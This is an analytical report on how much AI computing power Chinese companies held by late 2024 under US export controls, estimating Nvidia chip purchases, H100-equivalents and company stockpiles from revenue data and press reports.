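# Chinese AI Computing Power under Export Controls in 2024: Estimates and What They Implied

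## The chips, the export rules and how computing power is counted

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The policy is based on the idea that a government can ration computing power, or compute, because very few firms can make the chips. Two years later, nobody outside China could say with any precision how much compute Chinese companies had. There was no official count, and the chips had come through legal purchases from the American company Nvidia, stockpiling before new rules took effect, smuggling, and production by the Chinese company Huawei.

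The size of China's stock of AI chips at the end of 2024 mattered to the people who ran the leading American labs, because a lab leader who believes that a Chinese competitor is about to catch up has more reason to hurry than one who believes that the competitor is short of chips. The most thorough counts came much later, so lab leaders could not have used them at the time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, tries to add up every chip from every source. Its author was confident that the estimate was right within an order of magnitude, but would have been "shocked" if it were far more accurate than that.

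### Training, inference and linked chips

To train a model, a company runs it over an enormous quantity of text and keeps adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours, which is 318 years on a single chip. Two thousand chips could do the same work in 58 days if they worked in step. Keeping them in step is hard because each chip handles only a share of the data or the model, and the chips must keep exchanging results. While they wait for an exchange to finish, computing capacity that the owner has paid for sits idle.

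Running a finished model to answer users (inference) uses a chip differently from training. The model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, doing very little arithmetic on each one. In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it uses each weight it fetches in many operations. This is why, as a rule of thumb, arithmetic speed limits training, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, limits inference. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, applies this rule.

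A chip's usefulness depends on at least three speeds, which are how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it moves data to and from memory, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. American regulators restricted these at different times, and Nvidia designed its products for China to stay fast in whichever respects the current rule didn't limit.

### The export rules from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced the first rule on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, for any chip bound for China that met two conditions. The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its arithmetic score was at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second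 (TOPS) multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on, so a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 TOPS on 8-bit numbers or 300 TOPS on 16-bit numbers.

Nvidia's A100, then the standard AI chip, only just met both conditions for control. It performs 624 TOPS at 8 bits, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Its successor, the H100, comfortably exceeded both limits. But because the rule required both conditions, a chip with links below 600 gigabytes per second needed no licence, however far it exceeded the arithmetic limit.

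*DeepSeek* (2025), written testimony to the House science committee by Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. Officials had considered that Nvidia might build a chip over one threshold and under the other, but assumed that this would take the usual several years of development. Nvidia needed no new design, because it could modify its existing chips after manufacture. It builds them with redundant circuits so that a defect need not ruin the whole chip. It blew fuses on A100s to slow their links without reducing their arithmetic speed, and sold them as the A800. The H800 is the equivalent version of the H100. Its score is 8 × 1,979, or 15,832, more than three times the performance threshold, but it was legal because its links, at 400 gigabytes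 per second, were below the other threshold.

Former officials told Allen that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. This account of the delay relies on unnamed sources and reached outsiders through testimony in April 2025. The gap in the rules, however, was visible in the published text to anyone who read the two conditions together.

The second rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), was announced on 17 October 2023 and took effect in mid-November. It removed link speed from the test, so reaching the old arithmetic threshold of 4,800 was enough for a chip to be controlled. This caught both the A800 and the H800. The rule also added a second measure, performance density, which is the arithmetic score divided by the area in square millimetres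 of the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that officials worried that buyers would gather large numbers of weaker chips, each scoring just under 4,800. A data-centre chip with a score of only 1,600 now needed a full licence if its density reached 5.92. Chips in a band below these limits needed a quicker form of clearance.

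Nvidia responded with the H20, whose specifications closely follow the new limits. Its score is 2,368, and a score of 2,400 would have put it in the quick-clearance band. A chip scoring below 2,400 falls into that band only if its density is at least 3.2, and the H20, with a die of about 814 square millimetres, has a density of 2.9. Nvidia gave up most of the chip's arithmetic performance to keep it outside the band. The 2023 rule set no limit on memory bandwidth and dropped the earlier limit on link bandwidth, and the H20 has plenty of both.

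The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on 2 December 2024, extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that every leading AI chip needs. The threshold was 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of a stack, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau believed that all HBM then in production exceeded it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces New Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Controls*. The rule concerned Huawei's supply of parts more than finished chips. IFP noted in April 2025 that it covered HBM sold separately but not HBM already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could continue selling the H20. Exporters did not have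 to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December 2024, and the plan had been known since July. The rule therefore did not reduce the stock at the end of 2024, whatever its effect on Chinese production afterwards.

Chinese companies could order Nvidia's H20 without a licence throughout 2024. The US government began to require one in April 2025, which could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. IFP reported that by December 2025 the Trump administration had said it would approve H20 sales, and that Chinese regulators had banned imports of the chip.

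### H100-equivalents

Analysts usually add up such different chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e. A chip's H100e is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of an H100. ChinaTalk uses this unit, following the research group Epoch AI, whose data set of chip sales is the source for most of the speeds and dates below. The memory and link speeds are rounded from the makers' specifications, and the Huawei entries are approximate.

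| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (TOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Legal sale to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 2.0 | 600 | 2020 to October 2022 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia A800 | 624 | 2.0 | 400 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 900 | never | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 400 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 900 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 0.15 |
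| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560–800 | about 1.6 | about 400 | Chinese chip | about 0.35 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 | about 3.2 | about 780 | Chinese chip | about 0.77 |

The H20, for example, has an export-control score of 2,368. Dividing that by 8 bits gives 296 TOPS, and dividing 296 by the H100's 1,979 TOPS gives 0.15. A thousand H20s therefore count as 150 H100 equivalents (H100e).

The inputs for Huawei's chips are less certain. Published figures for versions of the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Epoch AI doubles these to get 8-bit speeds, which puts the chip between 0.28 and 0.40 H100e. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes its speed also doubles. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit speeds barely changes the ratios, because all seven chips run about twice as fast at 8 bits.

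### Where the unit misleads

The H20 is also the chip for which the unit is least accurate. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes, which takes about 21 milliseconds on an H100 and 17.5 on an H20, because the H20 has faster memory. The chip must also do roughly two operations per weight, which even the H20 finishes in half a millisecond. The H20's slower arithmetic therefore hardly matters, and it produces tokens about 20% faster, the same margin that IFP gives for its advantage over the H100 at inference.

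That margin depends on how many people the chip is serving. With many users at once, the chip reads the model's weights once for all of them but does the arithmetic separately for each. By the same simple calculation, the H20 loses its lead at a little over 40 simultaneous users, and the H100 is far ahead at several hundred. In real services, keeping track of long conversations takes extra memory traffic, which favours the H20, while reading in a long prompt is mostly arithmetic, which favours the H100. The 20% figure is therefore too simple, but 0.15 badly understates what an H20 can do for a company running a chatbot. Measured in H100e, 100,000 H20s are equivalent to 15,000 H100s, but by memory bandwidth they are equivalent to 119,000.

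By late 2024, inference as well as training had begun to matter in judging a rival at the frontier. OpenAI's o1, which appeared that September, improves its answers by spending more compute on each question. Labs also use inference to generate training data and to do reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts. IFP argued in April 2025 that engineers in the industry had seen the importance of chips like the H20 almost a year before. IFP was advocating a ban on the chip and made this claim in hindsight, but the hardware specifications support it.

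For the H800, by contrast, the unit overstates the chip's value. The H800 counts as a full H100 because the unit does not include link speed, but slow links are a handicap in large training runs, the work the unit suits best. The size of this handicap is hard to determine. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power to get the same results, and CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* treats this as the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s. That seems too large a penalty to attribute to the links alone, and Liang may have had other disadvantages in mind. Allen cites the observation that many of DeepSeek's technical improvements are ideal for chips with limited link speed, so a skilled lab could evidently recover part of the loss. A value somewhat below 1.0 would be fairer to the H800, but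 nobody has a good basis for choosing one.

Huawei's chips should probably also be counted at less than their rated speed. The H100e unit uses peak speed from a specification sheet, and a chip comes near that peak only if software keeps it busy. Allen testified that many of the Ascend chips customers had bought were underused because compatible software was lacking. According to reports that IFP relied on, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance at inference, although its specifications list 77% of the H100's arithmetic speed and about 95% of its memory bandwidth. A Chinese total in H100e is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on training capacity, but it may understate inference capacity, depending on the share of H20s.

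### Stock, purchases and rented chips

A country's compute stock is everything its companies hold on a given date. Its purchases or production are what it adds in a year. People easily confuse the two, which can make compatible estimates look contradictory. ChinaTalk concluded in 2026 that China had access to more than an eighth of the world's AI compute. IFP estimated in 2025 that China's output of AI chips would reach only 1–4% of American production that year. Both can be true because IFP's figure covers one year's domestic manufacture, while ChinaTalk's includes every import since 2020 and chips that Chinese companies only rent.

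The stock of chips is the right measure of what a lab could train at the end of 2024, because a chip bought in 2021 usually still works. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years, but neither it nor ChinaTalk subtracts chips that have failed or gone out of service. The omission matters most for the A100s, the oldest of which were four years old by then. Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use, since a chip can sit in a warehouse for months before anyone installs it. Annual additions are a better measure of whether China was catching up, because a country with a sizable stock can still fall further behind each quarter.

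The 2023 rule required a licence to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, but CSET explained at the time that Chinese companies could still legally rent such chips from foreign cloud providers, including American ones. ChinaTalk put this remote access at about 1 million H100e in 2026, out of a total of 2.8 million. It was the largest single source and also the least certain, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese labs could use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A commenter on the article objected, with some reason, because the chips in a training run need fast links to one another, and their distance from the engineers matters much less. The commenter thought Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were the more likely obstacle.

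Rented chips give a lab computing capacity, but a foreign company or government can change the terms. If ByteDance rents an H100 that an American company owns in a Malaysian data centre, the chip is part of both what ByteDance can use and what the American company holds, so a comparison of China and the United States has to count it under one or the other.

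## How many Nvidia chips China bought legally

Nvidia reports its revenue every three months but does not disclose how many chips it has sold to China. Analysts therefore estimate the number by dividing what Chinese customers spent by an estimated price per chip. According to figures compiled in 2026, those customers had legally bought about 1.4 million of Nvidia's main AI chips by the end of 2024, equivalent in computing power to about 361,000 H100s. More than two thirds of the chips were H20s, all sold in 2024, but they provided only 40% of the total computing power.

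### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI has published the most detailed version of this calculation. For example, in the three months to 27 October 2024, Nvidia's data-centre division took in $30.8 billion, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). Networking equipment brought in $3.1 billion of this, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia's data center revenue up 112% over last year*, which leaves $27.7 billion for compute. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services and attributes about 13% of the rest, or roughly $3.5 billion, to the H20. It assumes an H20 cost between $10,000 and $15,000 in 2024, and its central value of about $12,200 gives about 290,000 chips for the quarter.

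Only the revenue and the networking figure come from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia published no price for the H20 and did not report its sales separately in 2024, so Epoch AI takes the price from press reports and analysts. Epoch AI bases the 13% partly on China's share of Nvidia's entire revenue, which includes gaming cards, and partly on a disclosure that was not available in 2024. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter to 27 April 2025, which Epoch AI calculates was about 13% of compute revenue. The share therefore looks about right for the months just after the period the estimate covers.

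The 2023 estimate requires one more guess, because China was buying two chips, the A800 and the H800, and Nvidia did not report its revenue from each. Epoch AI attributes about 20% of revenue to the pair and prices the A800 at $10,000 to $15,000 and the H800 at $25,000 to $35,000. A mistake in the split would change the estimated number of chips much more than the estimated computing power. For example, moving $300 million from A800s at $12,000 each to H800s at $30,000 each would cut the count from 25,000 chips to 10,000 but raise the computing power only from 7,900 to 10,000 H100e.

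The one good outside check on Epoch AI's model is a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Errors of 8% and 15% are small for this kind of work, but the check doesn't test the model's estimates for China.

### The H20 in 2024

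The H20 should be the easiest chip to count, because Nvidia made it for China alone and began shipping it in February 2024. The usual estimate is about 1 million chips, based on revenue of about $12 billion and a price of about $12,000 per chip.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, forecast in the summer of 2024 that Nvidia would ship over 1 million H20s to China that year. Qian (2024), in *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales in China to Reach About USD12 Billion*, reported the forecast on 5 July, and TechNode's *Nvidia may earn $12 billion from shipping one million H20 AI chips* (2024) followed three days later. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China* gives a price of $12,000 to $13,000 per chip. The $12 billion appears to be the number of chips multiplied by that price. If so, dividing it by the price to estimate how many chips China bought only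 reproduces SemiAnalysis's forecast.

By the autumn the forecast had fallen to 900,000. Tom's Hardware's *Despite US sanctions, China has enough AI processors to build the world's* attributed that figure to SemiAnalysis when covering the firm's 28 October report, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). The figure was still a forecast, though only about two months of the year remained. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts put the year's shipments at about 1 million, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* uses the same round number for all Nvidia chips legally delivered to China in 2024.

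Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives quarterly figures, as of January 2026, of 139,117, 223,789, 274,454 and 325,386 H20s. They total about 963,000, or 144,000 H100e. Adding up the low ends and the high ends of the four 90% intervals gives a range of 743,000 to 1.25 million. This method assumes that an error in one quarter recurs in the others, which is fair here because the price is the largest source of uncertainty and a wrong price would affect the whole year. At $15,000 a chip, $12 billion buys 800,000 H20s, and at $10,000 it buys 1.2 million.

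Epoch AI's estimate is not fully independent of SemiAnalysis's, since both use much the same price reports. But Epoch AI takes its revenue figure from Nvidia's accounts, so its total gives the two forecasts some support by falling between them.

The quarterly figures are less reliable than the total. Epoch AI assigns the H20 a roughly constant share of compute revenue, so its count grows about as fast as Nvidia's worldwide sales, by 23% and then 19% in the last two quarters of the year. Nvidia's revenue from China grew much faster, from $2.5 billion in the quarter to April to $3.7 billion in the quarter to July and $5.4 billion in the quarter to October, according to figures DIGITIMES published in November 2024. The revenue figures fit better with analyst Claus Aasholm's estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China*, that H20 sales were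 growing 50% a quarter.

Epoch AI's numbers for early 2024 also look too high. They imply about $2.5 billion of H20 sales from February to April, which is as much as Nvidia billed to China for all its products. Kress had told investors to expect only a mid-single-digit percentage of data-centre revenue to come from China in those months (Fortune, 2024). Chinese companies probably received fewer H20s in the spring and more in the autumn than Epoch AI estimates, and the two errors should largely cancel over the year.

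### The A100, A800 and H800

ChinaTalk gives national totals for the earlier chips, using Epoch AI's data. The ranges below are the sums of Epoch AI's quarterly intervals.

| Chip | Period counted | Chips bought | Range | H100e | Range in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | – | 62,000 | – |
| A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 93,000–158,000 | 38,000 | 29,000–50,000 |
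| H800 | early 2023 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 94,000–144,000 | 116,000 | 94,000–144,000 |
| H20 | February to December 2024 | 963,000 | 743,000–1,251,000 | 144,000 | 111,000–187,000 |
| Total | | 1,398,000 | | 361,000 | |

ChinaTalk's total for legal imports is higher, at over 460,000 H100e, mainly because it runs to April 2025 instead of stopping at the end of 2024. About 530,000 of the 1.5 million H20s it counts came after December 2024. The total also includes chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, but AMD's sales to China were small. ChinaTalk counts about 3,000 AMD chips, or 582 H100e, before October 2022.

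The A100 figure is the weakest in the table, and it has no range because ChinaTalk's article gives none. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so nearly all of those it sold belong in the Chinese total. But it sold the A100 worldwide, so an analyst has to estimate what fraction went to China, and Nvidia's accounts did not list those sales separately. Epoch AI's data help little because they start in 2022 and count A100s only worldwide. ChinaTalk calls the breakdown "an imprecise science" and says it accounts for most of the uncertainty in its range for legal imports.

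An Nvidia disclosure from the end of the period offers a rough check on the estimates. When the US government first told Nvidia to stop selling A100s to China, at the end of August 2022, the company said it could lose up to $400 million in sales (Fortune, 2022). The filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million, Prevent Completion of H100*, shows that this sum was for a single quarter. At $12,000 a chip, $400 million would have bought about 33,000 A100s. ChinaTalk's total averages about 22,000 a quarter from the chip's launch in mid-2020, which is reasonable if Chinese purchases were growing. Epoch AI's estimate of 28,000 for the A800's first quarter on sale is also roughly consistent with Nvidia's figure.

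The check is weak because it relies on a single quarter and an assumed price. If Chinese companies had bought at the 2022 rate from the start, the total would be closer to 300,000. But another 100,000 A100s would add only 32,000 H100e, or about 9% of the total in the table.

### Sources of error

The price per chip is hard to estimate because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers. When it launched its own eight-chip A100 server in 2020, it asked $199,000, or about $25,000 a chip, while an A100 alone cost around $10,000 in 2023. Dividing all of Nvidia's compute revenue by the server price per chip gives too few chips. Dividing it by the price of a chip alone gives too many, because part of the revenue paid for the rest of the server. Epoch AI thinks this overcount is small. It cites a 2023 estimate that complete servers made up about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue,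 so that parts other than the chips made up less than 10%. It widens its price ranges to allow for those parts.

Epoch AI also counts sales of Nvidia's weaker data-centre chips as zero. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described two such chips, the L20 and L2, that Nvidia was preparing for China alongside the H20. Epoch AI therefore counts any Chinese spending on these chips as spending on H20s, which makes its H20 count somewhat too high.

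Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so fiscal 2024 falls almost entirely in 2023, and fiscal 2025 almost entirely in 2024. Its data-centre revenue was $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $115.2 billion in fiscal 2025, so using the fiscal 2024 figure for calendar 2024 would understate sales by more than half. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* has a smaller mismatch. It uses Nvidia's $6.16 billion of Chinese revenue "in the first half of 2024" as a proxy for chip purchases, but that figure covers two fiscal quarters that ran from late January to late July.

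Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. This assumption has little effect on a total for several years, but it could shift tens of thousands of H20s between 2024 and 2025.

Nvidia's revenue by country may not show where its chips went, because throughout this period the company divided revenue by the customer's billing address. According to Nvidia's filing for the October 2024 quarter, customers with addresses in Singapore accounted for $7.7 billion of revenue and those in China and Hong Kong for $5.4 billion, but shipments to Singapore were insignificant.

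In late 2025 Nvidia began assigning revenue to countries by the location of the customer's headquarters, and it recalculated the earlier years. *Segment Information*, from its annual report of February 2026, puts revenue from China at $25.0 billion for the year to January 2025. On the old basis, revenue from China was $11.6 billion for the first nine months of that year, and would have been about $17 billion for the full year if the last quarter had matched the one before it. So Chinese companies had apparently been buying billions of dollars' worth of products through addresses outside China. The new table also shows that most of the Singapore revenue belonged to companies based elsewhere, because all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China, including Singapore, together account for only $4.4 billion.

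The new figure is a better guide to what Chinese companies own but a worse one to what they brought into China, because it includes any unrestricted products they bought for offices or data centres abroad. It also includes gaming cards. Dividing all $25.0 billion by the price of an H20 would give 2.1 million chips, about twice any serious estimate for the year.

Some chips also left China after the sale. A Chinese manufacturer could buy A100s, build them into servers and sell the servers abroad. ChinaTalk does not subtract these exports, and there is no obvious way to measure them. H20 exports are probably rare, since customers outside China could usually buy an H100 instead. The A100 did not have the H20's disadvantage abroad, which is another reason to treat its total with caution.

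### What the October 2023 rule did to the mix

Fortune (2023) reported that China and the other destinations affected by the October 2023 rule had provided about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the rule. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* said that sales to China then "declined significantly", and China's share fell to a mid-single-digit percentage. Sales of the H20 more than reversed the fall in revenue, and by the October 2024 quarter Nvidia was billing China for a third more than it had a year earlier, in the last quarter before the rule took full effect.

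The H20 restored the number of chips China bought more fully than it restored their total computing power. In the year or so before the rule, Chinese customers bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, which averaged 0.65 H100e each. In 2024 they bought four times as many chips, but each H20 provides only 0.15 H100e.

| | A800 and H800, late 2022 to October 2023 | H20, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 237,000 | 963,000 |
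| H100e | 155,000 | 144,000 |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 632,000 | 3,851,000 |
| Approximate cost | $4.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Cost per H100e | $32,000 | $80,000 |

Chinese companies thus spent more than twice as much for slightly less arithmetic capacity. Even in the last quarter of 2024, the H20s added about 49,000 H100e, compared with 66,000 from the A800 and H800 in the third quarter of 2023. For training, the rule kept legal additions roughly level but made them two and a half times as expensive.

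Inference, however, depends more on memory. Chinese companies bought six times as much total memory bandwidth in 2024 as in the year before the rule.

In November 2023, only weeks after the export rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie had already reported the H20's advantage at inference. Nvidia had samples of the chip by then.

### What an analyst could have worked out in December 2024

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates did not exist in December 2024, but most of the inputs did. Nvidia's accounts to October were public and split revenue by division and by billing address. A price for the H20 and two forecasts of its sales were also public. An analyst could have estimated the number of H20s without either forecast, by subtracting the estimated revenue from other products from Nvidia's Chinese revenue and dividing the rest by the H20's price.

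Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2024 suggest that China spent about $0.9 billion a quarter on gaming cards and other products outside the data centre. China provided 14% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year, according to Newsfile's *Surging AI demand sees Nvidia full-year revenue hit $60.9 billion in 2023*, which makes $6.7 billion. Nvidia billed China for $10.3 billion in total, leaving about $3.7 billion for other products. The same calculation for the last quarter, when China's share of data-centre revenue was 5%, gives $1.0 billion. We can then estimate H20 sales in 2024 by assuming that other products still brought in about $1 billion a quarter, that the rest was for H20s at $12,000 each, and that sales in November and December continued at the previous quarter's rate.

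| Period in 2024 | Billed to China | Less $1 billion a quarter | H20s at $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 124,000 |
| May to July | $3.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 222,000 |
| August to October | $5.4 billion | $4.4 billion | 368,000 |
| November and December | not yet reported | $2.9 billion | 245,000 |
| Total | | $11.5 billion | 960,000 |

The result nearly matches Epoch AI's later figure, partly by luck. The calculation counts networking equipment as if it were chips, which could make the result about 10% too high if Chinese customers bought as much of it as others did. The result could also be too low, because sales had been growing by nearly half each quarter and may have kept growing in November and December, and because some H20s may have gone to customers with billing addresses outside China. The assumed price per chip matters more than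 any of these, and a range of $10,000 to $15,000 gives between 770,000 and 1.15 million chips. In December 2024, a careful analyst could have estimated about a million chips, give or take 25%.

The analyst could also have estimated how many A800s and H800s China bought. Nvidia's revenue for 2023 was public, and the press had reported prices for both chips that year. The analyst would still have had to guess how China's spending was split between them, but the split affects the H100e total only modestly. For the A100, the analyst would have had little more than the $400 million disclosure, and ChinaTalk did not have much more in 2026.

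## Stockpiling and what individual Chinese labs held

A national total is a poor guide to whether China could produce a rival to the leading American labs, because each model is trained by a particular company on chips that it owns or rents and has linked together. The 361,000 H100e that Chinese customers had legally bought by the end of 2024, which would have been a formidable stock for one lab, were spread across ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and many smaller buyers.

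Nobody publishes a breakdown of China's AI chips by company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates what each of the big American cloud companies owns but groups all Chinese buyers together and leaves the breakdown for later work. Outsiders have had to infer company holdings from leaked orders, remarks on earnings calls, technical papers and counts of server shipments. Leaked orders show what a company asked for, which may be more than it received. A technical paper usually describes one cluster, so it gives only a minimum for the company's total. Shipment counts are broader, but the analyst has to work out who ended up with the servers and which chips were inside.

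### The orders of 2023

In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter American rules. According to Data Center Dynamics' summary of the report, $1 billion was for delivery that year, including about 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion was for 2024. ByteDance already had 10,000 Nvidia chips and had ordered nearly 70,000 A800s, worth about $700 million, for 2024. Nvidia did not confirm the figures, saying only that internet companies spend billions a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead (Qian 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*).

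The four companies' reported order of 100,000 A800s is hard to reconcile with total sales. Of the 121,000 A800s in ChinaTalk's count, roughly 28,000 were sold in late 2022. That leaves about 93,000 for 2023, fewer than the four companies had reportedly ordered. Part of the gap comes from the price. The reported order works out at $10,000 a chip, while Epoch AI assumes $12,000. At $10,000, the same revenue would correspond to about 112,000 A800s, and the four companies would have taken nine in ten of them, which is possible but leaves very few for other buyers. Epoch AI may also have attributed too much of Nvidia's revenue to the H800 and too little to the A800, since it had to guess the split.

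A bigger problem with using the order as a guide to what the companies held is that it leaves out the H800. Chinese customers spent roughly $3.5 billion on H800s in 2023, and those H800s provided three quarters of the computing power they got from the two chips. The four largest internet companies presumably bought many of them. An estimate based on the August report alone would have credited the four with about 32,000 H100e for the year and missed most of what they were buying.

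Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) reported that ByteDance alone had ordered about $1 billion of chips that year, or around 100,000 A100s and H800s. That averages $10,000 per chip, so few of them could have been H800s, which cost far more. The *Financial Times* gave the same totals for four companies' A800s, so one account may be a garbled version of the other. SemiAnalysis did not attempt a breakdown by company. When the October 2023 rule came out, it wrote that Nvidia had shipped "hundreds of thousands" of A800s and H800s to China, which fits the later estimate of 237,000.

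By 24 October 2023, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and others had ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. Few of these can have arrived, because Nvidia disclosed that day that the new U.S. export rule applied to its chips immediately. Lim (2023), in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia had finished its 2023 deliveries and was trying to bring some of the 2024 orders forward before the rule took effect.

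At Epoch AI's prices, $5 billion would have bought about 130,000 H100e if spent entirely on A800s, or about 167,000 if spent entirely on H800s. The rule therefore stopped orders for roughly as much computing power as all the H20s China bought in 2024. Treating the August report as a record of purchases would also overstate China's stock by most of the $4 billion in chips then on order for 2024.

### What executives told investors

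After the October rule, several Chinese executives said their companies had already stocked up on chips. On 15 November 2023 Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that the company had enough H800s to develop Hunyuan, its main AI model, for "at least a couple more generations", Deng reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Lau added that Tencent had been the first to order H800s and had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tencent Stockpiled Nvidia AI Chips for ‘a Couple of Generations’* (2023).

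That month, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the company's reserves were enough to keep improving its Ernie chatbot for up to two years (TechNode, 2023). On the next quarter's call, he said "the next one or two years", according to Data Center Dynamics. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, said it had bought enough Nvidia chips for 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban* noted that it was unclear what 18 months' worth of chips meant.

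The claim that a stock of chips will last for two generations of models is unclear because training a model does not use up the chips. It means that the company expects to train its next two planned models on them, and how many chips that takes depends on how ambitious the plans are. Suppose a lab trains its current model in two months, and each new model takes four times as much computing. On the same chips, the next model would take eight months and the one after that 32. So a lab whose chips will last for two more generations either has far more of them than its current model needs or expects its models to grow slowly. Slow growth would not have worried an American competitor much.

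Lau and Li were also talking to investors who were nervous about the export rule, which gave them a reason to sound comfortable. But a listed company can't safely invent a stockpile, so their statements are good evidence that Tencent and Baidu had bought ahead, though not of how much they had bought.

### Omdia's count for 2024

In December 2024, the consultancy Omdia estimated how many Nvidia Hopper chips the largest buyers, including two of these companies, had bought that year. The Hopper generation includes the H100, the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory), the H800 and the H20. The *Financial Times* published most of the figures below in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, and Data Center Dynamics published the figure for xAI and Tesla. The last column assumes that the American companies bought only H100s and H200s and that the Chinese ones bought only H20s.

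| Buyer | Hopper chips in 2024 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | 230,000 | 34,000 |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 34,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 | 224,000 |
| xAI and Tesla | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 196,000 |
| Google | 169,000 | 169,000 |

The *Financial Times* explained that the Chinese orders included the weaker H20, but some articles that repeated its figures left this out. Confino (2024), in *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*, called Hopper chips "top-of-the-line" and ranked ByteDance and Tencent just behind Microsoft without mentioning the H20. TMTPost's *ByteDance and Tencent Lead NVIDIA GPU Purchases in 2024* (2024) stated that the two companies had bought H100s and H200s. A reader of either article would have concluded that ByteDance had bought slightly more computing power than Meta, when it had probably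 bought less than a sixth as much.

"Including" leaves open the possibility that some of the 230,000 were better chips. Nvidia could not legally have sold those to ByteDance or Tencent without a licence, but Omdia works from companies' disclosed capital spending, server shipments and information from suppliers, so it might count as ByteDance's some servers that were smuggled, or that another company owned abroad and rented to it. Each tenth of the order that was H100s or H200s would add about 20,000 H100e. ByteDance's total for the year would be 83,000 H100e if a quarter were, and 132,000 if half were.

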